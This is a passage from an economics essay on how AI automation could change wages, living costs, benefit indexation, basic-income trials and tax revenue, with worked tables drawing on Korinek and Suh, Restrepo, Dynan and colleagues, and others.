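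Trammell and Patel reach the same conclusion with a simpler argument. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, which is why accumulating capital has tended to raise wages. Robots would not lose value in this way, because they can do the work themselves. They accept that the historical evidence is against them so far, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital is not a close substitute for labour. Their forecast therefore depends entirely on machines becoming a different kind of capital.

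In a reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) lists several things that are conflated in the original argument, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Owners have to spend part of their income replacing worn-out equipment. If 90 percent of income goes to robot owners and they spend half of it on replacements, capital's share of the remaining income is 82 percent, which still leaves workers with only 18 percent.

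Labour's share of income can be tiny without pay being low if the economy is large enough, so wages have to be considered separately from that share.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes a machine far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet. Over time, machines become able to do more of the tasks. Machines and people are interchangeable at the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest.

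Automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable but crowds workers into them, as happens when AI pushes office workers into physical jobs. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how many machines there are. The table below uses Korinek and Suh's production function and starting values, in which machines can already do 61 percent of tasks. Output and the wage both start at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Amount of capital | Output | Wage |
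|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Today's | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | Today's | 131 | 44 |
| 80% | Double | 214 | 119 |
| 95% | Double | 239 | 36 |
| 95% | 10 times | 1,058 | 182 |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,100 | 36 |

When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, pay falls by more than half without more investment, but rises by a fifth if the capital stock doubles. With enough capital, pay can keep rising even when people do only 5 percent of tasks. When machines take over that last 5 percent, pay falls by four-fifths, although output is higher than ever.

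One unit of capital here means enough machines to do as much as one worker. In the model, labour stops being scarce and pay collapses when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds the units' share of the combined number of units and workers. The model starts with 4.6 units per worker, so if nobody invested, pay would collapse once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. At 95 percent automation, preventing a collapse takes 19 units per worker.

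In their simulations, wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually. If full automation arrives in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then, while output growth climbs to 18 percent a year. In a third simulation, a burst of automation still leaves many tasks to people. Wages collapse there too and start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up, which would be a hard wait for households without savings.

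Faster automation can raise wage growth, but only up to a point. With the same values, long-run wage growth is highest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages stop growing above 18 percent. Korinek and Suh show that a government could keep wages growing by holding automation to that pace, but the country would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

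The wage collapse also depends on technology otherwise standing still. If machines also do research, everything becomes more productive, and wages eventually rise even after labour is no longer scarce. A scarce natural resource has the opposite effect. If it earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow simulation, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh did not model both at once, so we can't tell from their work which effect would be stronger.

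### Restrepo's guarantee

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about pay. He agrees that labour's share of income goes to zero and that nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, including the energy for physical work. But he argues that total wages would be higher than before artificial general intelligence.

In his proof, he imagines a zone without AI, where some workers go back to the old methods. If the economy already uses everyone as productively as possible, moving people into the zone cannot raise output. So they must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

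The two results are compatible because Restrepo starts from an economy in which no machine can do any human work. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage in such an economy would be 36 on the table's scale, the same as after full automation. Today's wage of 100 is much higher because machines already do many tasks while people are still needed for the others. Restrepo's proof therefore does not rule out a steep fall from today's pay. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, likewise find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from partial to full automation.

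People in the zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in that case, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually as firms acquire more of it. If firms have enough computing power but need better algorithms, a worker's wage can drop abruptly once a machine can do the last task that worker could do. People without savings are the least able to cope with a sudden drop.

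### Work that customers want people to do

Some demand for human work would remain even with perfect robots. A concert audience, for example, pays partly to see people perform. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell supposes that people value the first machine-made goods ten times as much as the first human services, but gradually get their fill of the goods. If the supply of human services stays at one unit per person, labour's share of spending under his formula rises from 15 percent when there are 2.5 units of machine-made goods to 52 percent when there are 5 and 99 percent when there are 10.

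Trammell doubts that this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as minerals, natural beaches and patented products. Armies and litigants can keep buying more machines as long as their opponents do. Time is also limited, and an evening at a concert takes time away from things that machines have made far more enjoyable. Americans now spend 1.1 percent of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and pay in that industry is less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

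Who would do this work also matters for the poorest. A few famous performers could collect most of the money. Care and hospitality employ many more low-paid people, whose prospects depend on whether patients and diners insist on human staff. Restrepo thinks people may well keep doing such work, but that their pay could never rise above the cost of automating it. He also asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

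### What gets cheaper and what does not

Falling prices could partly make up for a fall in a worker's pay. Suppose robots make chairs, and a worker's hourly pay equals the hourly cost of running a robot. If that cost halves, the worker's pay halves and the price of chairs falls by about half. The worker can still afford about as many chairs, but only half as much of anything whose price has not changed, such as land.

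Automation lowers a product's price only to the extent that labour and machines account for that price. Take a $100 plumbing repair, of which $70 is for labour, $20 for parts and $10 for the van and fuel. If a robot does the work for $7, the repair costs $37. If automated factories also halve the price of parts, it costs $27. Even a free robot would save the customer only another $7. Any further saving would depend on materials, energy and whether plumbing firms compete.

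Housing may or may not become cheaper. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a typical house's value comes from the building or, in cities, from being near other people. If robots make construction cheap and a city lets developers build, rents should fall. If planning rules fix the number of homes, rents depend on what tenants can pay, and cheaper construction mostly benefits landowners.

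The price of human services moves with pay, so home care will stay expensive for as long as care workers earn well.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe a grimmer possibility in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Machines and people both need energy, minerals and space. If the owners of machines can profitably pay more for these than other people can, they will bid up the price of necessities.

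Suppose an acre of farmland grows food that sells for $1,000 a year and leaves the owner $200 after costs. A company offers $600 a year to use the acre for solar panels to power its computers. The land will stay in farming only if the food brings in another $400, so the price of the food has to rise by 40 percent. Workers can then become poorer even if their wages aren't cut. In the extreme case, people could no longer afford what they need to live.

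Korinek describes the world before the industrial revolution in similar terms. Land was scarce and people were not, so pay stayed close to subsistence.

Natural resources account for about 5 percent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, and that share shows few signs of rising, so it does not yet point to such a squeeze. They think the share could stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels ever filled the planet. In the meantime, robots could also help by building power plants and homes. The nearer danger is local, in cities where homes are already short or on electricity grids that cannot expand quickly, and a world average would not reveal it.

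### How much rent can cancel

A hypothetical household that rents its home and spends $30,000 a year illustrates how falling and rising prices combine. Its budget is loosely based on recent Consumer Expenditure Surveys from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The lowest-income fifth of American households spend about two-fifths of their budgets on housing and utilities, about 15 percent each on food and transport, and about a tenth on health care. The price changes are assumptions about the ten years after robots become common.

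| | Today | Price change | Cost of the same purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and utilities | $2,700 | +20% | $3,240 |
| Food | $4,800 | −10% | $4,320 |
| Transport | $4,500 | −30% | $3,150 |
| Health and personal care | $3,300 | −10% | $2,970 |
| Clothes, furniture, phones and the rest | $5,700 | −40% | $3,420 |
| **All except rent** | **$21,000** | **−19%** | **$17,100** |
| Rent | $9,000 | +43% | $12,900 |
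| **Total** | **$30,000** | **0%** | **$30,000** |

The household saves $3,900 on everything except rent, so a rent increase of 43 percent, or about 3.7 percent a year for ten years, cancels the whole gain. The household could absorb a slightly larger increase by buying more of whatever has become cheaper. If the rent stayed the same, the household would be better off unless its income fell by more than 13 percent.

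The break-even increase depends mainly on how much of the budget goes on rent:

> break-even rent rise = average fall in other prices × (share spent on everything else ÷ share spent on rent)

If other prices fall by the same 19 percent, a household that spends half its budget on rent breaks even when rent rises 19 percent. One that spends 15 percent on rent could absorb a rise of 105 percent. The same price changes can therefore make a well-off tenant richer and a poor tenant poorer.

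### How soon robots could do manual work

Many people doubt that robots will take most manual jobs soon. Korinek wrote in September 2024 that robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away, though he expected AI to design them if people had not done so.

The number of robots in use supports the sceptics. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation. *From immigrants to robots*, a study of data from 1996 to 2016, estimated that one more robot reduced an industry's jobs and pay by about as much as two or three more workers would. If each robot counts as three workers, the world's industrial robots are equivalent to about 14 million workers, in a global workforce of around 3.5 billion. Most also stay in one place in a factory and repeat a few movements, unlike an electrician rewiring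 an old house.

Replacing a billion manual workers at that rate would take about 330 million robots. Factories would need more than 40 years to build them if production kept growing at about 9 percent a year, roughly its pace in the decade to 2024, but only about nine years if production doubled every year. The forecast depends on whether robots start to build robots, which cannot be inferred from past production figures.

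Driverless taxis are probably the most advanced case of AI doing physical work in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported more than 14 million rides in 2025. That is enough to show that the technology works commercially, but those rides were in a handful of American cities.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to expect slow automation. The first is that some abilities might need impractical amounts of computing. They saw a sign of this in the best score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which was 16 percent, but newer models have since solved most of that test, so this reason is now weaker. Their second reason, cost, is stronger. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The same cost problem applies to robots, which also have to be built,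 delivered and repaired.

Machines will probably replace manual workers later than office workers, but some manual jobs will go sooner than others. Driving, warehouse work and cleaning large buildings are likely to be automated before plumbing because they involve predictable places and repeated movements. These jobs also employ more poor people than plumbing does.

### When the poorest gain without larger transfers

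A working household gains without any new transfer if its pay rises faster than the prices of the things it buys. That requires several conditions to hold together:

- Some essential work still needs people, and it includes jobs that people can get without years of training.
- Investment keeps up with automation, so that displaced workers do not crowd into too few tasks.
- Companies compete, so that lower costs reach customers.
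- The supply of homes and energy grows quickly enough that rents and bills don't swallow the savings on other goods.

All of these conditions could hold for many years while automation is partial, but full automation removes the first. Real pay could then rise only if technology kept making each machine more productive and scarce land and energy did not absorb the gain.

Few of the poorest have paid work, so even in the favourable case most of them would gain only indirectly, through a relative's pay or lower prices.

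If real pay fell in jobs that robots cannot yet do while output grew, that would be a warning sign. It would suggest that labour was becoming less scarce well before full automation, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Another warning sign would be robots, chips and other equipment becoming more expensive relative to consumer goods over several years, because Caselli and Manning's result on average pay would no longer apply.

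In an interview, Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One rough measure worth tracking is how much human labour goes into making another robot, including the mining, the chips and the power supply. If that amount fell towards zero, the number of robots could grow very quickly, and the slow growth of the past would not help predict what came next.

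The most useful measure of prices is an index of what the poorest tenth buy. If rent and energy push that index up faster than the poorest tenth's incomes rise, cheaper goods elsewhere in the economy are not making up for it.

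## Keeping social programmes in step with growth

Because so few of the poorest tenth have paid work, their gain from a boom depends largely on how their benefits rise from year to year. Economists call the rule for the yearly rise indexation. A government that promises to maintain a benefit may mean any of these:

- It buys as much as before, because it rises with prices.
- It keeps the same ratio to wages.
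- It keeps the same share of GDP per person.

These promises diverge over decades in a slow-growing economy, but within a few years in a boom. Suppose GDP per person is 100 and a benefit is worth 20. GDP per person then grows by 10 percent a year for ten years while the labour share falls from 60 to 22.9 percent, as in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case. The figures are adjusted for inflation.

| The benefit rises with | Value after ten years | Share of GDP per person |
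|---|---|---|
| Prices | 20.0 | 7.7% |
| Wages | 19.8 | 7.6% |
| GDP per person | 51.9 | 20.0% |

A benefit that rises with prices becomes very cheap to keep, but its recipients gain nothing in real terms. Linking it to wages is usually more generous, but here it does no better because labour income per person has fallen slightly. Without AI, 2 percent growth would have raised a GDP-linked benefit to 24.4, well above what recipients get under either of these rules.

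Britain has raised its working-age benefits roughly in line with prices for decades. According to the Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard* (2023), basic unemployment support fell from 24 percent of average earnings in 1980–81 to 14 percent. If GDP per person grew by 10 percent a year, a price-linked benefit would fall by the same proportion relative to GDP per person in under six years. Low benefits were one reason the government had to create a furlough scheme during the pandemic and add £20 a week to Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit.

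Total spending can hide this decline. The Resolution Foundation's *Social Insecurity* puts British spending on benefits for non-pensioners at 1.7 percent of GDP in 1948–49 and a forecast 4.5 percent in 2026–27, yet the basic unemployment benefit fell to half its 1970s level relative to earnings.

### What faster growth would do to the US budget

The American budget uses several indexation rules. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates what would happen to the budget if AI sped up growth and Congress changed nothing. It starts from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later.

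In their first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, GDP is 16 percent higher than CBO projects, and debt is lower by 39 percentage points of GDP. Of those 39 points, 30 arise because spending on everything except interest grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the existing debt shrinking relative to the economy, after allowing for higher interest rates, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP.

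Pensions fall behind wages because Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. Suppose real wages grow by 5 percent a year and a worker retires today on $20,000 a year. A similar worker who retires in 20 years will start on about $53,000 in today's money, while the earlier retiree will still get $20,000.

Health spending keeps up better in the long run. CBO assumes that Medicare spending per patient does not respond to faster growth for the first ten years, but eventually grows somewhat faster than GDP per person. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, lags a little more because growth lifts some people above its income limit. CBO assumes that food aid, veterans' benefits and insurance subsidies do not respond to growth. Dynan and colleagues assume that the spending Congress votes on each year, such as defence, education,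 transport and research, rises with inflation for a decade, then gradually returns to growing in line with GDP. On that assumption, its share of GDP falls from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from not passing growth on to pensioners and public services. Dynan and colleagues suspect that part of this improvement is illusory, because Congress has for decades kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP. Much of the money that growth would provide for fixing the debt could not also be used to make the poorest better off.

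In the second scenario, growth is the same, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of the population. Debt falls by 49 percent of GDP instead of 39, because the richest fifth pay more of their income in federal taxes, 25.9 percent on average compared with 20.6 percent for all households. More people stay poor enough to qualify for Medicaid than in the first scenario, but the added cost is smaller than the extra revenue. The budget therefore improves more when four-fifths of Americans gain nothing from the growth, although the government could also better afford to help them.

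The third scenario adds job losses, with AI keeping about 3 million people out of work at any given time. That is more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs America lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007. Dynan and colleagues put the debt at roughly the same level as in the second scenario because they assume the people still employed make up for the lost work. They do not count the extra benefits jobless people would claim.

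In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) try to estimate such costs. They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP, but that more than half of this gain could disappear. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might claim income support, and income might shift from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. Higher interest rates and an AI arms race could erase the rest of the gain.

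Even today's pensions are not secure. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund that finances Social Security could run out in 2032, and Medicare's a year later. Unless Congress acts, Social Security could then pay only what its own taxes bring in, mostly from wages.

### How people drop out of programmes

A benefit can rise quickly and still miss people who do not qualify for it. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, show that a single formula can describe most transfer programmes. For a benefit with an income limit, it comes down to this:

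> benefit = maximum − withdrawal rate × (earnings above the threshold)

If a benefit pays at most $10,000 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above a threshold of $5,000, a care assistant who earns $15,000 gets $5,000. If a boom raises the assistant's pay by 34 percent, to $20,100, the benefit drops to $2,450, which cancels half of the raise. If pay halves to $7,500, the benefit rises to $8,750 without any change in the law. Programmes like this insure people well against falling wages. But in a boom, a threshold that rises only with prices gradually excludes people whose pay is growing, even if they are still poor compared with everybody else.

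Other programmes pay only people who work. In 2017 the Earned Income Tax Credit gave a parent of two 40 cents for each dollar of earnings, up to a maximum of more than $5,500 a year. A parent who lost all paid work would have lost the credit too. Since Congress reformed cash welfare in 1996, it has required work and had a lifetime limit.

Under these rules, working-age adults without children or a disability get very little. Hoynes and Rothstein calculate that in 2016 their households received an average of $500 a person in cash, food aid and tax credits, adjusted for household size, compared with $12,600 for elderly households. A graduate who can't get a first office job because of AI would probably fall into this group, which receives the least help in America.

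Gaps in a work record can also lower a worker's pension decades later. US Social Security pensions are based on a worker's 35 best-paid years, so someone who works only 25 years has average earnings in the pension formula 29 percent lower than someone who works 35 years at the same real pay. Many Americans also get health insurance through their employer and lose it with the job. Dynan and colleagues expect widespread job loss to put pressure on the government to expand public insurance.

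### Why care and teaching may cost more

Programmes that provide services face a further problem, because their costs depend on pay elsewhere in the economy. Suppose a care worker earns $40,000 and looks after four people, so care costs $10,000 per person. A boom raises pay in other manual and service jobs by 34 percent. The care service has to match that rise or lose its staff, so the same care now costs $13,400 per person. A budget that has risen only with prices buys a quarter less care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

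The cost disease also distorts measures of how much the poorest people consume. If statisticians value a free school place at what it costs, a teacher's pay rise looks like extra consumption for the pupil, even though the lessons are the same. Statisticians need to adjust for the price of the service before they count a gain.

AI might reverse the problem by letting each teacher or carer help more people, or by holding down pay in the other jobs they could take. If many displaced office workers moved into care work and pushed its pay down by 10 percent, the same budget would buy 11 percent more care. That would benefit patients but leave care workers, many of whom are poor, worse off.

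### Ways of reaching the poorest

Means-tested benefits give the poorest the most per dollar spent, if people claim them. Some do not, because claiming is complicated or humiliating. Free services for everyone, such as preschool, care for the elderly or public transport, carry less stigma and may win more support from voters, according to Dynan and colleagues. They cost more, since richer people use them too, and families cannot use them to pay rent. Poor families need both, so the choice is mainly how to divide the money between benefits and services.

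People who lose a job to AI need a different kind of help. American unemployment insurance usually pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The system already exists, and workers don't have to prove that AI caused their layoff. But it leaves out many gig workers, and six months may be too short for someone whose occupation is shrinking. Longer payments would help, though jobless people search harder as their benefits get close to running out. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues finds that benefits should be higher when jobs are scarce.

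Wage insurance makes up part of the loss when a person takes a new job that pays less than the old one, whereas unemployment insurance stops once the person is working, however low the wage. Until its authorisation lapsed in 2022, a small US scheme covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, so a worker who went from $44,000 to $36,000 got $4,000 a year. Studies found that the scheme raised employment and earnings in the short run but did not noticeably change earnings in the long run. Wage insurance does nothing for people who never find another job, and it can pay one cashier more than another simply because the first used to earn more.

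Retraining has a mixed record. Dynan and colleagues report that the most effective programmes choose applicants carefully and teach skills that local employers want. Even good training can lose its value as technology keeps changing which skills are in demand, and one study of workers displaced by trade found that the effect of retraining on yearly earnings had faded by the end of a decade. Much of the debate over the China shock took place after the damage was done. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could legislate now for support that starts automatically if unemployment stays above a set level.

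None of this helps much if there are too few jobs. The government could then hire people itself, as the Works Progress Administration did in the 1930s, when it employed about 3 million people in a labour force of 50 million. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues favour jobs in personal care. Hiring the 3 million people in their third scenario at $40,000 each would cost $120 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of US GDP, not including equipment and management.

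Public jobs would also give people some of the recognition that a benefit cannot provide. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent said they would prefer guaranteed public jobs if machines did almost all paid work, and 31 percent would prefer a monthly payment to every adult. But a job guarantee would not cover children, most pensioners and people too ill to work.

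### What a universal basic income would cost

A universal basic income avoids most of these gaps by paying everyone. Hoynes and Rothstein define it as a cash benefit large enough to live on that goes to most of the population and shrinks slowly or not at all as earnings rise. Recipients don't have to prove that they are looking for work, and they don't lose the benefit when they find a job.

The difficulty is the cost. Paying each American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, about what the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The payments would total about 16 percent of GDP, because each one would equal about 16 percent of GDP per person.

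The gross cost overstates the burden on taxpayers. Suppose income averages $60,000 a person and a flat tax of 25 percent funds the $15,000 payment. Someone with no other income gains the full $15,000, and someone with $20,000 gains $10,000. A person on $60,000 pays $15,000 and gets it back, while a person on $200,000 loses $35,000. Much of the money the government collects therefore goes back to the people who paid it. Even so, a 25 percent tax on top of existing taxes would be a very large increase.

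Many proposals would save money by abolishing existing benefits, which could hurt the people who now receive them. Replacing every American transfer programme with $12,000 for each adult would cut the average older person's transfers by more than a third, according to Hoynes and Rothstein, because pensions and Medicare are worth much more than the new payment. If the government kept Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, abolishing the other programmes would cover only about a fifth of the cost, and disabled people and poor families with children could still be worse off.

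Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, argue that a basic income would be extremely expensive and do very little to reduce inequality. Their criticism is fair for a plan that takes money from targeted programmes and spreads it over everyone, but much less persuasive for a basic income paid for by the rich and added to existing benefits. Hoynes and Rothstein think such a plan could redistribute a very large amount to the poor.

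Fast growth would make even the generous version affordable. After ten years of 10 percent growth, $15,000 each in today's money would cost about 6 percent of GDP. But recipients would have gone ten years without a real increase.

### What the cash trials found

Critics have long worried that people would stop working if the government paid them anyway. Three randomised trials in rich countries give the best evidence. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examines payments in Texas and Illinois, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) examines a German trial. VATT's *The Finnish Basic Income experiment* (2021) reports the results of a trial run by Finland's government.

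| | Payment | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | Participation in the labour market 4.1 points lower; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 people aged 21–40, living alone and not unemployed at the start | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
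| Finland | €560 a month for two years, replacing the minimum unemployment benefit | 2,000 unemployed people | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, compared with 49 days in the control group |

The American payments raised household income by about 40 percent. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 28 cents, partly because partners worked less too, so a family was still 72 cents better off. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, and gains in well-being faded after the first year.

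In Germany the fall in hours cost the government about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment. There were so few recipients that Bernhard and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of this loss, or a change in employment of up to five percentage points in either direction. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction.

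The Finnish trial instead let unemployed people keep their payments if they found work, and it dropped the requirement to look for work. The amount they received while unemployed hardly changed. At a monthly wage of €2,000, taxes and lost benefits took 43 percent of the extra pay, down from 66 percent. People still worked about as much as before, which suggests that neither the requirement nor the small financial gain from working had been their main obstacle.

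Reviews of American guaranteed-income pilots disagree about whether the payments raise or lower employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised trials and found that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average but fell by 3.2 points in the four largest. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it also draws on studies without random assignment and on participants' own accounts. The group campaigns for cash programmes and has funded some. The large trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and the typical pilot lost over a third of its participants before the end. A moderate fall in work is the most likely effect in the United States.

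A national scheme could work differently from these trials. Wages and rents might adjust if everyone received the money, and taxpayers would have to fund it, whereas around 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's project page, *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The Texas and Illinois trial excluded people on disability benefits and people in subsidised housing, and Illinois passed a law so that recipients would not lose food aid or Medicaid. The trial's results therefore show the effect of adding cash to other benefits, and provide little evidence about a basic income that replaces them.

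If AI made jobs scarce, a fall in the number of people looking for work would matter much less, and the size of the payment and how it rises would matter more. On a 2025 panel hosted by the magazine Asterisk, Saffron Huang of Anthropic worried that a basic income would cover only the bare minimum, and that people who lived on it could only hope the payments would not shrink.

### A rule that would make the poorest gain every year

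The simplest law to stop the safety net from staying bare would guarantee everyone a minimum income, whatever their work record, and raise it each year by inflation plus 2 percent. Someone living on it would be 22 percent better off after ten years, and would keep up with growth of 2 percent a year in a scenario without AI.

The table shows the cost of a programme in which a tenth of the population lives entirely on a benefit that starts at 20 percent of GDP per person. Such a programme would cost 2 percent of GDP today.

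| The benefit rises with | Cost after ten years of 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1.6% of GDP | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Prices plus 2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| GDP per person | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In a boom, the extra 2 percent a year costs the country less than 0.2 percent of GDP by the tenth year. The poorest still get a shrinking share of the boom, as their benefit falls from 20 to about 9 percent of GDP per person. Linking the benefit to GDP would prevent that, but the benefit would then fall in a recession. Britain protects its state pension from such falls with the "triple lock", which raises it each year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent. Because the pension rises in each recovery without having fallen in the slump before it, it takes a growing share of GDP.

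The rule should also use a price index based on what the poorest tenth buy. If cheaper phones and furniture lowered average prices by 10 percent, but high rents kept a poor tenant's costs unchanged, a benefit tied to average prices would buy the tenant 10 percent less. The rule would be failing if the guaranteed minimum, adjusted for the prices the poorest tenth pay, did not rise for two or three years while GDP per person grew.

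Households that also depend on wages need larger benefit increases when their pay falls. If a household gets 40 percent of its income from a job and the rest from benefits, and its real pay falls by 3 percent in a year, its benefits must rise by 2 percent above prices to keep its real income from falling, and by more than 5 percent to raise it by 2 percent. A means-tested top-up can provide part of this increase automatically, but every fall in pay adds to the government's bill.

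The cost still depends heavily on how many people need support. If 40 percent of the population had no other income, benefits that rose each year with prices plus 2 percent would, after ten years, cost 3.8 percent of GDP with growth of 10 percent a year and 8 percent with ordinary growth.

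## Which taxes could raise the money

Most rich countries would struggle to raise another 4 or 8 percent of GDP with the taxes they have, because those taxes fall mainly on pay. If AI makes pay a smaller share of national income, those taxes will bring in a smaller share too, just as more people need help.

The table gives 2023 figures from *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. It leaves out a few small taxes.

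| Percent of tax revenue | OECD average | United States | Germany | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 9.3 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 5.6 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Value-added tax (VAT) and other taxes on goods and services | 31.3 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| **All taxes, percent of GDP** | **33.7** | **25.6** | **37.3** | **20.6** |

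Income tax and social security contributions supply about half of revenue in the average member country and nearly two-thirds in the United States and Germany. Some income tax comes from dividends and capital gains, so the share that comes from pay is slightly smaller. Chile raises most of its revenue from other taxes, but it collects much less overall. Corporate tax matters more outside rich countries. It averaged 17.3 percent of revenue across 135 countries and territories in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

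Governments have recently relied more on labour taxes. Tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and OECD (2025) attributed the rise to these taxes, which many governments had increased to cover growing spending.

### Whether growth would outrun the loss

Some analysts think the worry about lost tax revenue is overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, from May 2026, calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before the US government collected less than it does now. It starts from a labour share of 57 percent, a 17 percent tax on labour income and revenue of $4.7 trillion. Ordinary growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion after a year. The labour share would have to drop to about 52 percent within that year to cancel the rise, and to 21 percent by the tenth year to hold revenue below its starting level. ITIF thinks this borders on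 implausible, since the US labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

But collecting as many dollars as today is an easy target. ITIF's figures imply GDP growth of about 4.4 percent a year, including inflation, and the same number of dollars will buy much less in ten years. The next table shows the same calculation for two stricter targets, assuming growth of 2 percent a year after inflation.

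| What revenue must match in year ten | Lowest labour share that allows it |
|---|---|
| Today's revenue in dollars (ITIF's test) | about 21% |
| Today's revenue after inflation | about 39% |
| Today's share of GDP | 57% |

The last target is the most realistic for social programmes. Carers' and teachers' pay tends to rise with the economy, and benefits have to do the same if the poorest are to share in its growth.

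ITIF also weakens its case by subtracting the tax lost on wages without adding the tax collected on the profits that replace them. If the government taxed those profits at 15 percent, a ten-point fall in the labour share would cost it 0.2 percent of GDP instead of 1.7 percent. The cost would be higher if AI replaced well-paid office workers first, because they pay more than 17 percent in tax. If they paid 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for the richest fifth of households, the same fall would cost 1.1 percent of GDP.

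Fast growth could make up for losses of this size. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labour share is about 15 points lower by 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32 percent higher. By ITIF's method, federal revenue would then be about 13 percent higher than without AI, even with no tax on the extra profits. ITIF is therefore probably right that AI would not bankrupt a government whose economy was booming. The danger is that the labour share falls while growth stays ordinary. An early sign would be revenue shrinking as a share of GDP for two or three years, with no recession and no change in tax rates.

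### What low taxes on capital cost

In the fourth budget scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, twice as much as in the other three, and GDP is 35 percent higher after three decades. Unemployment gradually rises by 2 percentage points, and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

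The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second, but it lowers federal debt by the same amount, 49 percent of GDP, because the gains are taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues apply a rate of 25.9 percent to the mixture of pay and profits that the richest fifth receive in the second scenario, but only about 15 percent to the profits in the fourth. If the government could collect 25.9 percent in the fourth scenario too, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP, and would stand at about 81 percent of GDP after 30 years instead of 126.

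They reach 15 percent in three steps. For every $100 of new profit from AI:

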